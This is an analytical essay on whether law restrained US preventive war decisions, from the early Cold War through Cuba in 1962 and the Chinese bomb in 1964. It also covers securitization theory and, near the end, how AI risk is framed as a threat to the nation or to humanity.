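The restraint in these records was narrower than Article 2(4)'s ban on force. Nitze's group rejected a surprise attack on moral grounds, but a few pages later recommended covert operations to support "unrest and revolt" in countries allied with the Soviet Union. If that meant arming and training rebels, it would be a use of force under the International Court of Justice's later ruling in Nicaragua v. United States.

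Eisenhower drew a similar distinction in practice between preventive war and covert intervention. At the press conference where he rejected preventive war, he was next asked about Guatemala, where the CIA had helped to overthrow the government in June, and he said that the American ambassador there had done "an excellent job". If his government had been chiefly concerned with obeying the Charter, it should have worried about both kinds of operation. Aversion to America launching its own Pearl Harbor could explain why it rejected preventive war but approved of the coup.

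Moral self-image, or officials' sense of what their country does and does not do, better explains that pattern. This sense need not match any treaty. Officials already hold it when they discuss a plan, so it can restrain them quickly and in secret, without a foreign government discovering the plan or threatening a penalty. They also know that voters may share it.

The weakness of appeals to the nation's character is that nobody has to accept a particular version of it. Matthews used the American Revolution to argue that starting a war could be a patriotic tradition. Eisenhower could imagine that a duty to future generations might require starting one. A treaty at least gives opponents of an attack a fixed text to cite against a president who sees the nation's character differently.

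Law may have shaped the self-image. American prosecutors at Nuremberg had recently helped to convict German leaders of waging aggressive war, which may be one reason Truman associated aggressive war with dictators, though this is an inference. The Attorney General attended the discussion of basic policy at the December 1954 meeting, but the record contains no legal objection to preventive war from him or anyone else.

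### Why historians disagree

Marc Trachtenberg, in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), found that preventive thinking was widespread and serious between 1949 and 1954. He argued that American leaders knew their nuclear advantage would not last and felt pressure to use it, and that this affected their strategy even though they did not choose preventive war. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel, who followed the debate from 1945 to 1955 in "War for Peace" (1990), also concluded that Americans took the idea seriously. Kenney's letter, the arguments that Nitze's group felt it had to answer, and above all Eisenhower's private memorandum support both accounts. The advocates included the Navy Secretary and the head of the Air War College, so it is hard to dismiss them as a few cranks.

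Scott Silverstone put more weight on the refusal, arguing in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that a norm against preventive war restrained American leaders in the early Cold War. His best evidence is NSC 68, a secret document that raised a moral objection separately from a military one. The way advocates of preventive war argued also supports his case, since they probably would not have tried to get around a norm that nobody held. Matthews admitted that he was asking a democracy to behave unusually, and others claimed that the war had already begun.

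These findings are compatible, because a norm can stop people from doing something that many of them are tempted to do. The disagreement is over how much the norm contributed when the military reasons against attacking were also strong. If a shortage of bombs had been the main obstacle, the case for attacking should have improved greatly between 1948 and 1952, when the American stockpile grew from 50 to more than 800 and the Soviet one was still small. Official policy did not move towards war in those years, which supports Silverstone's emphasis on the norm.

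But a larger stockpile did not solve the other military problems. The Red Army could still have overrun Western Europe, and by 1952 the Soviet Union had some bombs that it could use against American allies. By the time the United States had enough weapons to do enormous damage, it could no longer expect to escape retaliation. Dulles and Humphrey both stressed the loss of allies, which a government without moral scruples would also have feared.

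The documents therefore contain evidence that moral concerns restrained the two presidents, though how strongly is uncertain, and almost no evidence that legal concerns did. Neither president ever had to decide on a preventive strike that his advisers thought would work, with few losses and little risk of a world war. Later presidents came closer to facing that choice over Cuba in 1962 and the Chinese bomb in 1964.

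## Cuba in 1962 and the Chinese bomb in 1964

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building launch sites for nuclear missiles in Cuba, about ninety miles from Florida. An American spy plane had photographed them two days earlier. Kennedy seemed to have an option that Truman and Eisenhower never had, a preventive strike that looked both small and likely to work. The sites were few and close to American airfields, and the missiles did not yet seem ready to fire. Kennedy secretly recorded many of his meetings, so historians can hear what his advisers said before he decided what to do.

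### From air strike to quarantine

Kennedy at first wanted to bomb the missiles, telling his advisers that day, "We're going to take out these missiles." The group, later called the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, discussed bombing only the missiles, bombing airfields and air defences as well, and invading the island. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, raised the idea of a naval blockade, which would stop more weapons from arriving but would not remove those already there.

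George Ball, the Under Secretary of State, argued that bombing without warning would be like Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and that people expected such behavior from the Soviet Union. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, became the best-known advocate of this view. He later said he had written a note on the first day saying that he now knew how Japan's prime minister had felt while planning Pearl Harbor. But in a recording from the same day, he wonders whether the United States could stage an incident as an excuse to invade. By 19 October he was telling the group that a surprise attack, which would kill thousands of Cubans and many Russians, was not in the American tradition.

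Dean Acheson, who had been Truman's Secretary of State, wanted an air strike and thought the comparison was silly. Japan had attacked a distant fleet without warning, whereas Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union in September not to put such missiles in Cuba.

Ball and Robert Kennedy objected more to surprise than to force. The president could have met their objection by warning the Soviets before an air strike, but Soviet crews might then have hidden the missiles or prepared to fire them. A blockade avoided this problem because it didn't depend on surprise. It also let the president keep the air strike in reserve.

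### The lawyers' advice

On 19 October the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, asked for the legal position. Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, thought the United States could claim self-defence. His department had concluded in August, before anyone had found missiles, that self-defence could justify force against Soviet missile bases in Cuba.

Leonard Meeker, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, took a narrower view of the UN Charter. He said even a blockade would be a use of force, and that the missiles were not an "armed attack" on any country. The Soviet Union would veto any Security Council resolution authorising force, so he suggested using the Charter's chapter on regional organisations. Under the Rio Treaty of 1947, members of the Organization of American States (OAS) could recommend force by a two-thirds vote. The department's Latin America expert expected to get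 the necessary fourteen votes immediately and several more within a day. Robert Kennedy worried that a failed or delayed vote would put the president in an impossible position.

This advice favoured the blockade because the United States could announce it, ask the OAS to approve it and then begin. Consulting twenty governments about an air strike would have revealed the plan in advance, so a strike would have had to rely on the claim of self-defence that Meeker's advice undermined.

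Kennedy chose the blockade on 20 October and announced it on television two days later. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. On 23 October the OAS approved it by nineteen votes to none. Uruguay abstained while its delegate waited for instructions, then voted in favour. Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia did not support wording that could have authorised an attack on Cuba itself. Kennedy signed the order that evening, after the vote, and the quarantine began the next morning.

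The quarantine's legality was doubtful. Article 53 of the Charter forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. American lawyers argued that the quarantine was not enforcement, because the OAS had only recommended it, and that the Council had in effect allowed it by not stopping it. Many lawyers found this unconvincing. Even if the quarantine broke the law, it was a much smaller breach than bombing Cuba would have been, so law may still have restrained Kennedy.

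### Chayes and Acheson on what law did

Abram Chayes, who later helped develop the managerial model, was the State Department's legal adviser during the crisis. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1974) he argued that law had narrowed the choices, helped to justify the one Kennedy made, and supplied an organisation to act through. He did not claim that it had determined the decision. He also explained why the government had not relied on Article 51. If "armed attack" covered the mere placing of weapons, he thought, legal justification would become trivial. The Soviet Union could have made the same claim about American missiles in Turkey.

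Acheson disagreed in a speech to the American Society of International Law in April 1963. He said the quarantine was not a legal issue, because the Soviet Union had challenged American power and prestige, and "law simply does not deal with such questions of ultimate power". He added that "the survival of states is not a matter of law". But he accepted that legal procedures had been useful, since they could delay drastic action and make governments consider other views.

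Chayes and Acheson were closer than the quotations suggest. Chayes claimed that law influenced mostly how the United States acted, and Acheson conceded some of that. They disagreed about whether law had any authority over the basic choice. Acheson's position is partly an opinion about what statesmen ought to do, which the record cannot refute. As a description of this crisis it is incomplete, because officials asked what the law allowed before they chose a response and then planned the quarantine around an OAS vote. But Kennedy had committed himself on television before the OAS met, and he might well have gone ahead without its approval. Chayes was also defending his own office's advice.

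### The missiles that bombers might miss

A rival explanation for the quarantine is military. On the first day of the crisis, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that an air strike could never be certain to destroy every missile. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, could not promise to destroy them all either. Taylor thought it would probably destroy 90 per cent of the known missiles at best. A surviving missile might destroy an American city. Kennedy also feared that if he attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would seize West Berlin and the European allies would blame him.

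These dangers probably explain more of the decision than law does. They would have given Kennedy strong reasons not to bomb even if he had cared nothing about the Charter or Pearl Harbor. But the generals took the 90 per cent estimate as a reason for a larger attack, not for leaving Cuba alone. And doubts about bombing do not explain why Kennedy waited for the OAS before signing the order. The best evidence that law mattered therefore concerns the form of the operation and a delay of about a day. Moral objections to a surprise attack seem to have influenced some advisers more than law did.

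The quarantine was dangerous too. On 27 October the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried nuclear torpedoes. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, recounts how the crew, out of contact with Moscow for two days, thought the Americans were trying to kill them. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because he believed that the Americans were not attacking. Leys takes this to show that the legality of self-defence matters. It may, but Arkhipov's main judgement was factual, and a sensible officer could have reached the same decision without thinking about law.

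The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb

Within three months Kennedy was considering another preventive attack, this time on China, which had decided in 1955 to build nuclear weapons. One of his advisers recalled that Kennedy expected China's first nuclear test to be perhaps the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable", and that the United States should be ready to act unless China stopped.

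Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show that Kennedy's government had made plans for action against China's nuclear facilities and looked for partners. Bundy later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". William Foster, who directed the US arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities. In June 1963 Foster himself told a White House meeting that with Soviet help the United States could deal with China "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". The government cut that phrase when it first published the record, as Burr (2014) explains in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

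These remarks fit badly with the idea that Kennedy had a settled moral objection to surprise attack after Cuba. An anonymous bomber would have struck without public warning, but hiding who was responsible would have spared the United States some of the shame and damage to its reputation. Foster was recalling Kennedy thinking aloud, not reporting a decision, and he gave his account after Kennedy's death.

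The Joint Chiefs had already examined ways of forcing China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. In April 1963 they listed sabotage, blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional bombing and even the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who had pressed Kennedy to bomb Cuba, called overt force "unrealistic" in his cover note to the report. He warned that China might retaliate, the war might spread, and a unilateral attack would be hard to justify to other countries. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly surrendered.

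### Harriman's approach to Moscow

China and the Soviet Union had been allies, but by 1963 they were quarrelling and the Soviet government had stopped helping the Chinese nuclear programme. In May Bundy suggested to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that they discuss the programme privately. Dobrynin complained instead about an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up that plan in return for Soviet help, but Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

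In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, an experienced diplomat, to Moscow to negotiate a treaty limiting nuclear tests. On the 15th he told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Harriman got the treaty but no help with China. Khrushchev denied that a nuclear China would threaten the Soviet Union. He thought the bomb would make the Chinese more restrained, because people who lacked nuclear weapons shouted loudest.

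Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could not have discussed an attack on another communist state even if he had wanted to. Chinese and Soviet delegates had just broken off bitter talks on ideology. If word had leaked that he was considering an American attack on China, he would have lost authority over communist parties everywhere.

Kennedy kept looking for other methods. In September he met Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, whose government still hoped to retake the mainland. Chiang wanted to send commandos against the nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another operation like the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961, which he said had rested more on hope than on realistic judgement. The two governments agreed to study a raid.

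By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air attacks. The plan needed so many flights that they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. Kennedy had died in November, so nobody can know whether he would have approved any of this.

### Robert Johnson's analysis

While the generals worked on how to attack, Robert Johnson of the State Department's Policy Planning Council asked whether an attack was necessary. In a 1963 study, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. The United States could devastate China, while China could not yet reach the United States, so Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. He expected neighbouring countries to become more nervous and perhaps less willing to side with the United States, but he thought Washington could reassure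 them. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff told Bundy that if Johnson was right, there was less reason to attack.

Robert Johnson (1964), in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, then compared the ways of doing it. His top-secret study and the papers that summarised it raised objections to each:

- An American air attack would need heavy bombing to put the plants permanently out of use.
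- Taiwan lacked the bombers for an attack of its own, and nobody would believe that the United States had not helped.
- The United States had no agents in China who could sabotage the sites.
- A hundred men from Taiwan might parachute in and wreck key equipment at one plant, but they were unlikely to destroy it completely or to survive.

He considered a covert attack the most politically feasible option, but preferred to reserve it for use after China had attacked somebody. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by only about four or five years, and Chinese forces might retaliate against Taiwan. The United States could not be sure of having found every site. If it missed one and China went on making bombs, it would have suffered the political damage of an attack without stopping the programme.

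Some officials looked at much the same evidence and disagreed that the danger was small. Bundy complained that a summary of Johnson's earlier work "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens, of the arms control agency, later objected that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than a similar loss would hurt China. In October 1964 a Pentagon office forecast that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might put 100 million American lives at risk.

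### Law in the China papers

Robert Johnson assumed from the start that an open attack needed "some form of political justification". He ruled out an attack that was "simply a power play" as too damaging, even if the Soviet Union joined in. He did not cite the UN Charter. Walt Rostow, the head of his council, did not include the State Department's legal adviser in his list of the agencies and offices that had discussed a draft. In the Cuban crisis, by contrast, officials had asked for legal advice before Kennedy decided what to do.

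In the part of the study most concerned with law, Johnson asked whether the United States could create a right to act by first negotiating treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and the production of material for them. He found the idea hopeless. France would probably refuse to join, and without France the Soviet Union would refuse too. Even if governments agreed on economic sanctions, he saw a "very wide" logical, legal and political gap between that agreement and an American attack on a country that had never signed. A treaty that provided for economic sanctions would imply that military ones were not allowed.

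He also thought an attack would be harder to justify after China's first test, because other countries would increasingly accept China as a nuclear power, as they had accepted France. On this point, concern about legitimacy worked against restraint by giving anyone who wanted to attack a reason to do so soon.

He expected an attack to be much easier to justify if it answered major Chinese aggression across a border. Article 51 draws a similar line, so the ban on force may have shaped his idea of what other countries would tolerate. But he also expected them to be angry because they would fear a wider war, and because many would see white Americans trying to keep non-white countries militarily inferior. His study does not show how much of the expected political damage came from law.

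### The decision of 15 September 1964

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a test site at Lop Nur, in western China. In early September Robert Johnson again warned of lasting political damage if the United States attacked first, in a memorandum summarised by Burr and Richelson (2001) in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. On 15 September Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and the head of the CIA, John McCone, met at the State Department. They preferred a Chinese test to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", but left open an attack on the nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting. They also proposed asking the Soviet Union about joint action, which could include a warning or a preventive attack. President Lyndon Johnson approved these recommendations the same day.

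The advisers' objection to an "unprovoked" attack may have been legal or moral, but they were willing to consider an equally unprovoked one if the Soviet Union took part. Soviet participation would have reduced the danger of war and made international criticism easier to bear, but it would not have made the attack lawful. The Security Council could not have authorised the attack unless Taiwan, whose government then held China's permanent seat, went along, and nobody appears to have suggested asking the Council.

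Bundy met Dobrynin on 25 September. The ambassador took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it would have no importance against either of their countries. Burr and Richelson judge that his answer effectively settled the argument over an attack.

They also think President Johnson was anxious to avoid war with China. He was campaigning as the peace candidate, and when he sent more forces to Vietnam in 1965, he still avoided actions that might bring China in. The election cannot be the whole explanation, since he was willing to approach the Soviet Union weeks before the vote. But the election, Robert Johnson's analysis and the Soviet refusal together gave him ample reason to wait.

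China tested its bomb on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had said that a test could come at any time but was more likely to come within the next six to eight months. The bomb contained enriched uranium from Lanzhou. American analysts had assumed that it would contain plutonium produced at Baotou, which had no plutonium reactor. Robert Johnson's study of April 1964 had described the Lanzhou plant as incomplete, although the plant had produced its first weapons-grade uranium three months earlier. The raid that Kennedy and Chiang discussed would therefore have struck a plant that was not doing what the Americans thought.

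This supports Johnson's warning about intelligence, but when officials decided, they knew only that their intelligence had gaps, not how wrong they were. A government more confident in the same mistaken information might have attacked.

### Other attacks on nuclear programmes

Cuba and China are famous partly because a president held back, so they could be misleading about how governments usually behave. To reduce this problem, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They compared these statistically with cases in which a state could have attacked a nuclear programme but did not consider it. The targets belonged to countries without nuclear weapons, so the study excludes the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

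Attacks on nuclear programmes are rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without the bomb. Many came during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway that supplied the German programme, and the attacks by Iran and Iraq on each other's reactors in the 1980s. The American attack on Iran in 2025 also came during a war. Israel's bombing of Osirak is the best-known exception.

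Fuhrmann and Kreps found three main predictors. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had already fought the other country, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. In 1963 China met all three conditions with respect to the United States, which it had fought in Korea. According to an online atlas of replications, researchers who re-ran the original data and code got the same estimate for previous violent conflict, 2.845, which confirms the calculation but not the theory behind it.

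Fuhrmann and Kreps also find evidence against the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks on nuclear programmes. They conclude that states will accept severe consequences if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. This casts doubt on the idea that the ban on force protects nuclear programmes through other governments' disapproval.

But their result does not show that law or condemnation never stops an attack. A study that groups attacks with plans that governments seriously considered and then dropped can explain why leaders consider attacking without explaining why they decide against it. Kennedy's and Johnson's discussions of China count as evidence of willingness to use force, although neither president attacked. There were also so few attacks that the statistics could easily miss a modest effect. Researchers can find abandoned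 plans only where governments have opened their records, so secretive states may have considered more attacks than the data include.

Rachel Whitlark's *All Options on the Table* (2021) puts more weight on individual leaders. She argues that whether leaders consider preventive force depends partly on what they believed before taking office about how dangerous the spread of nuclear weapons is and whether a particular enemy can be deterred. Kennedy and Johnson faced the same Chinese programme with many of the same advisers, but Kennedy was much more alarmed and encouraged planning for an attack, while Johnson thought the United States could live with a Chinese bomb.

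The comparison is imperfect. Kennedy probably never saw Robert Johnson's 1963 study, and he died before Johnson finished his study of ways to attack. By late 1964 the Soviet Union had also refused several times to help. Kennedy might have become more cautious when he had to approve a real plan. Still, if Whitlark is right, the belief that determines whether a leader wants to attack often forms before any lawyer or analyst gives advice.

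### Why law mattered more in Cuba

There is no good evidence in either case that law decided whether to attack. Kennedy had military reasons to avoid bombing Cuba, and Lyndon Johnson had military and political reasons to leave China's nuclear programme alone. In Cuba, law helped to shape the measure Kennedy chose and delayed his order until the OAS had voted. It appears not to have changed the form or timing of American policy towards China, except perhaps by contributing to the political damage that Robert Johnson predicted from an attack.

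One reason for the difference is that Meeker could offer Kennedy a way to act. The quarantine was forceful enough to satisfy many of the advisers who wanted to act, and the OAS could approve it within a day. Robert Johnson looked for a similar procedure against China and found only treaties that would take years to negotiate and that France and the Soviet Union would probably reject. A lawyer in the China discussions could have told officials not to attack, but could not have offered them a lawful way to stop the bomb.

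## Securitization and the suspension of ordinary rules

Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable, while Robert Johnson thought the United States could live with one. Only Kennedy's view made an attack on China's nuclear programme seem reasonable. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain how a view like Kennedy's can override ordinary rules, through a process they call securitization. A speaker presents something as a threat to survival, and an audience that agrees will tolerate measures it would normally reject. Scholars call this approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where Buzan and Wæver worked.

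### Speaker, audience and threat

Governments debate most public issues, spend money on them and handle them under existing rules. A securitized issue has moved beyond those rules because people believe survival depends on it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares road accidents with terrorism. Road accidents kill many more people each year, but since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

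The speaker, or securitizing actor, is usually a minister, a general or somebody else whose warnings are taken seriously. The referent object is the thing whose survival the speaker says is in danger. It is often the state but can be an economy, a religious community or a species. The audience is the people whose agreement the speaker needs, such as voters, legislators or fellow officials.

Claiming that something threatens survival is only a securitizing move. The move succeeds when the audience accepts that the threat is existential and that it warrants exceptional measures. People can accept that a threat is existential without accepting exceptional measures. NSC 68, the 1950 report by Paul Nitze's group, told the Truman administration that the Soviet Union endangered the survival of the United States, but it recommended rearmament and rejected a first strike.

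In *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, Stritzel (2007) sets out the Copenhagen School's "facilitating conditions", which make securitization more likely to succeed. The speaker has to follow the "grammar of security", a plot in which survival is at stake, time is running out and escape is still possible. The speaker also needs authority with the audience. It helps if the alleged threat is something people already fear, such as tanks near a border.

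The theory borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that people use some statements to do things rather than describe the world. A couple who say "I do" at a wedding are getting married. Their words are neither true nor false, but they can fail to work, for instance if the person conducting the ceremony has no authority to marry them. The Copenhagen School studies warnings about national survival similarly, by looking at what they allow a government to do.

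### Iraq and its two audiences

The American campaign for war with Iraq shows how much securitization depends on the audience. On 7 October 2002 President Bush said in Cincinnati that the United States could not wait for final proof of the danger, which might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". His speech closely followed the grammar of security. It described a threat of mass death, warned against delay and proposed disarming Iraq as the way out. Bush also had a president's authority, and his listeners had lived through the attacks of 11 September 2001 a year earlier.

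Within days Congress authorised war, by 296 votes to 133 in the House of Representatives and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Its resolution let the president use the armed forces as he thought necessary against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq".

The Security Council heard much the same warning and did not accept that it justified war. In November 2002 it voted unanimously to send inspectors back with wider powers. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented American intelligence to the Council on 5 February 2003. A month later Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a resolution to authorise force, and the invasion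 began three days later.

Several things could explain why Congress and the Council answered differently. The Council had inspectors' reports that Congress did not have in October, and many members of Congress faced an election in November. France and Russia had commercial and strategic reasons to oppose an American war. The votes also do not show what each legislator believed. Senator Hillary Clinton voted for the resolution but said that broad support for it would make success at the UN more likely and war less likely.

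Bush's securitizing move persuaded Congress but not the UN Security Council. He needed only Congress to go to war, because it could supply the troops and money. The Council could have made the war legal, which would have helped him get some bases and allied funds, but it could not stop the invasion.

### Criticisms of the theory

Thierry Balzacq argued in "The Three Faces of Securitization" (2005) that the Copenhagen School had put too much weight on words. He treats securitization as persuasion, and its success depends on the audience's experience and mood, the speaker's power over the audience, and events outside the speech. Bush's words would probably have had less effect in August 2001, before the September 11 attacks. Balzacq also distinguishes the moral support leaders seek from the public from the formal support of an institution such as a parliament or the Security Council. A leader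 may have one without the other, and a decision to go to war usually needs some formal support.

Stritzel complains that researchers often cannot tell which audience matters or when it has accepted a claim. He also finds the theory inconsistent, because Buzan and Wæver sometimes describe securitization as a process in which people come to share a view of a threat, and sometimes as something a speaker completes just by speaking. Finally, he asks whether the model suits a dictatorship, where listeners may be silent because they are afraid.

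The Copenhagen School could answer that even dictators have to persuade somebody, such as their generals or party colleagues. That seems right, but such audiences rarely leave public records, so outsiders may not learn that a dictator's move has worked until the army attacks. If the attack is the only evidence that the audience agreed, outsiders cannot use the agreement to explain the attack, which is the same circularity that threatened Franck's theory of legitimacy.

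Other critics find it strange to study threats without asking whether they are real. Soviet missiles really were in Cuba in 1962, and a government that dismissed every such warning as rhetoric would eventually ignore a true one. Defenders reply that the theory is meant to explain why some warnings change what a government can do, and that false warnings can do this too. The weapons that Bush described did not exist, but his warning helped to start a war. This is a good answer for a historian but much less useful to an official who has to decide whether to act on a warning.

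Rita Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts ideas from the just war tradition to securitization. In her view, it is justified only if there is an objective existential threat, the referent object deserves protection, and the speaker sincerely means to protect it. The expected good must also outweigh the harm, and exceptional measures must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

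With hindsight, the invasion of Iraq fails Floyd's first test, and it probably failed the last one even at the time. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that the remaining disarmament work would take months, not years, so a less harmful alternative was already under way. The first test is hard to apply in advance when the threat is a forecast, but officials can usually ask whether ordinary measures still have a chance. People who say that survival is at stake tend to give that question little attention.

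### Survival as a legal argument

A government that believes its survival is at stake can declare that the ordinary rules do not apply, as Acheson did when he said the survival of states was not a matter of law. More often it uses one of the law's exceptions, as the State Department's lawyers suggested in their 2026 footnote on Iran. This leaves the ban on force formally intact but widens the exception.

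The International Court of Justice discussed state survival in an advisory opinion of 8 July 1996. The UN General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. All fourteen judges agreed that any such threat or use was unlawful if it was contrary to Article 2(4) and did not meet the requirements of Article 51. They split seven to seven on the most difficult paragraph, which passed on the casting vote of the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. In that paragraph, the Court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this was still true in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", with a state's "very survival" at stake.

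The dissenting judges had opposite reasons. Three thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful. Rosalyn Higgins objected that the Court had left open the possibility that a use that violated humanitarian law could still be lawful, which even the nuclear powers had not claimed. Bedjaoui voted for the paragraph but warned in a declaration that it would be foolhardy to put the survival of a state above the survival of humanity.

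The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons gives little support to preventive force. The Court left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in self-defence when its survival is at stake, but Article 51 of the UN Charter still determines when the right to self-defence begins. A government that bombs a rival's laboratory because of what it might produce in two years is not in the circumstance the Court described. But the Court also referred to every state's fundamental right to survival. In a crisis, a government's lawyers could quote that phrase and leave out the rest of the sentence, which ties the right to survival to self-defence under Article 51.

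A state might also plead necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule if this was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". But the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to codify international law, stated in 2001 that necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression. The law on force therefore contains no general exception for survival, and a government that wants one has to stretch the meaning of self-defence.

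### How restraints fail together

The main theories of compliance rely on different people and motives, but the belief that a nation must act now or perish weakens all the restraints they describe. This makes it less likely that one restraint will hold when another fails. Suppose that routine, consultation and concern for the future each fail to stop an illegal attack one time in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together only once in 125 times. But if a government comes to hold that belief one time in five, they could fail together almost that often.

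When officials believe the nation's existence is at stake, they are less likely to follow routine, because anyone who insists on the usual procedure in an emergency seems not to have understood the situation. Urgency and secrecy also reduce the number of people who hear about the plan. Allies and legislators who do not know about it cannot object, and a government lawyer who does know may appear to be weighing a treaty against the nation's existence. The belief also leads the state to give less weight to the future, including most of the harm it would suffer from a bad reputation, as the worked example based on Guzman's theory showed.

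These restraints do not always fail. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers thought they faced a grave danger but still asked for legal advice, and they had six days to argue before the president announced his decision. This suggests that believing there is no time may weaken restraints more than believing the danger is great. Early and reliable intelligence can therefore protect several restraints at once.

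### The nation or humanity

People who warn about AI disagree over whose survival is at stake, and so over which measures look defensive. If the referent object is the nation, the threat is a rival's lead, and building faster looks like self-defence. So does sabotage, the basis of the proposed deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If the referent object is humanity, the threat is the technology, whoever builds it. A government then has to worry about its own laboratories too, and limits that bind both sides look defensive.

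Buzan and Wæver call securitization on a scale larger than the state "macrosecuritization". In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), they explain that their theory had concentrated on states and similar groups because such groups can easily present one another as threats, whereas people who speak for the whole world have trouble finding an audience. They argue that claims made on a larger scale still deserve study.

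Humanity has no government to speak or act for it. The political scientist Nathan Sears therefore concluded in his dissertation that its security depends on the great powers. According to the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, the success of macrosecuritization depends mainly on whether these powers reach a consensus or remain rivals. Arguments for protecting humanity compete with arguments for protecting the nation, and states have repeatedly failed to take extraordinary action for humanity's sake.

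The first attempt to control nuclear weapons fits this account. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, told its members they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities, and no state would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first. Each government recognised a danger to the world but rejected a sequence that would leave its own country exposed in the meantime. They never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

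Sears's theory explains successful macrosecuritization by great-power consensus, but that consensus is close to what success means, so the theory may describe success more than explain it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also think existing studies struggle to explain why nobody has macrosecuritized nuclear weapons or climate change. They look instead at ideas about time, because a warning of extinction implies that humanity's time could run out.

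Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question Sears's largely positive view of using security to protect humanity. There is reason for caution, since somebody has to carry out the exceptional measures, and a great power that claims to act for everyone may accept fewer limits than one that claims only to defend itself. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, made humanity the referent object when he called in Time magazine for an international halt to the most advanced AI and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Speaking for humanity may encourage governments to accept joint limits, but it may also justify force against a government that refuses them.

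The two referent objects also overlap. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) observes that neglecting humanity's survival in nuclear politics undermines national security, since no nation would be safe if advanced civilisation collapsed. A purely selfish government could therefore favour joint limits on AI if it believed losing control of the technology was likely enough.

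### American and Chinese language on AI

In Washington the usual referent object is the nation. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. AI companies have promoted the same view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025. It read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang had an interest in being believed because Scale AI did business with the US military, though this does not show that he was wrong.

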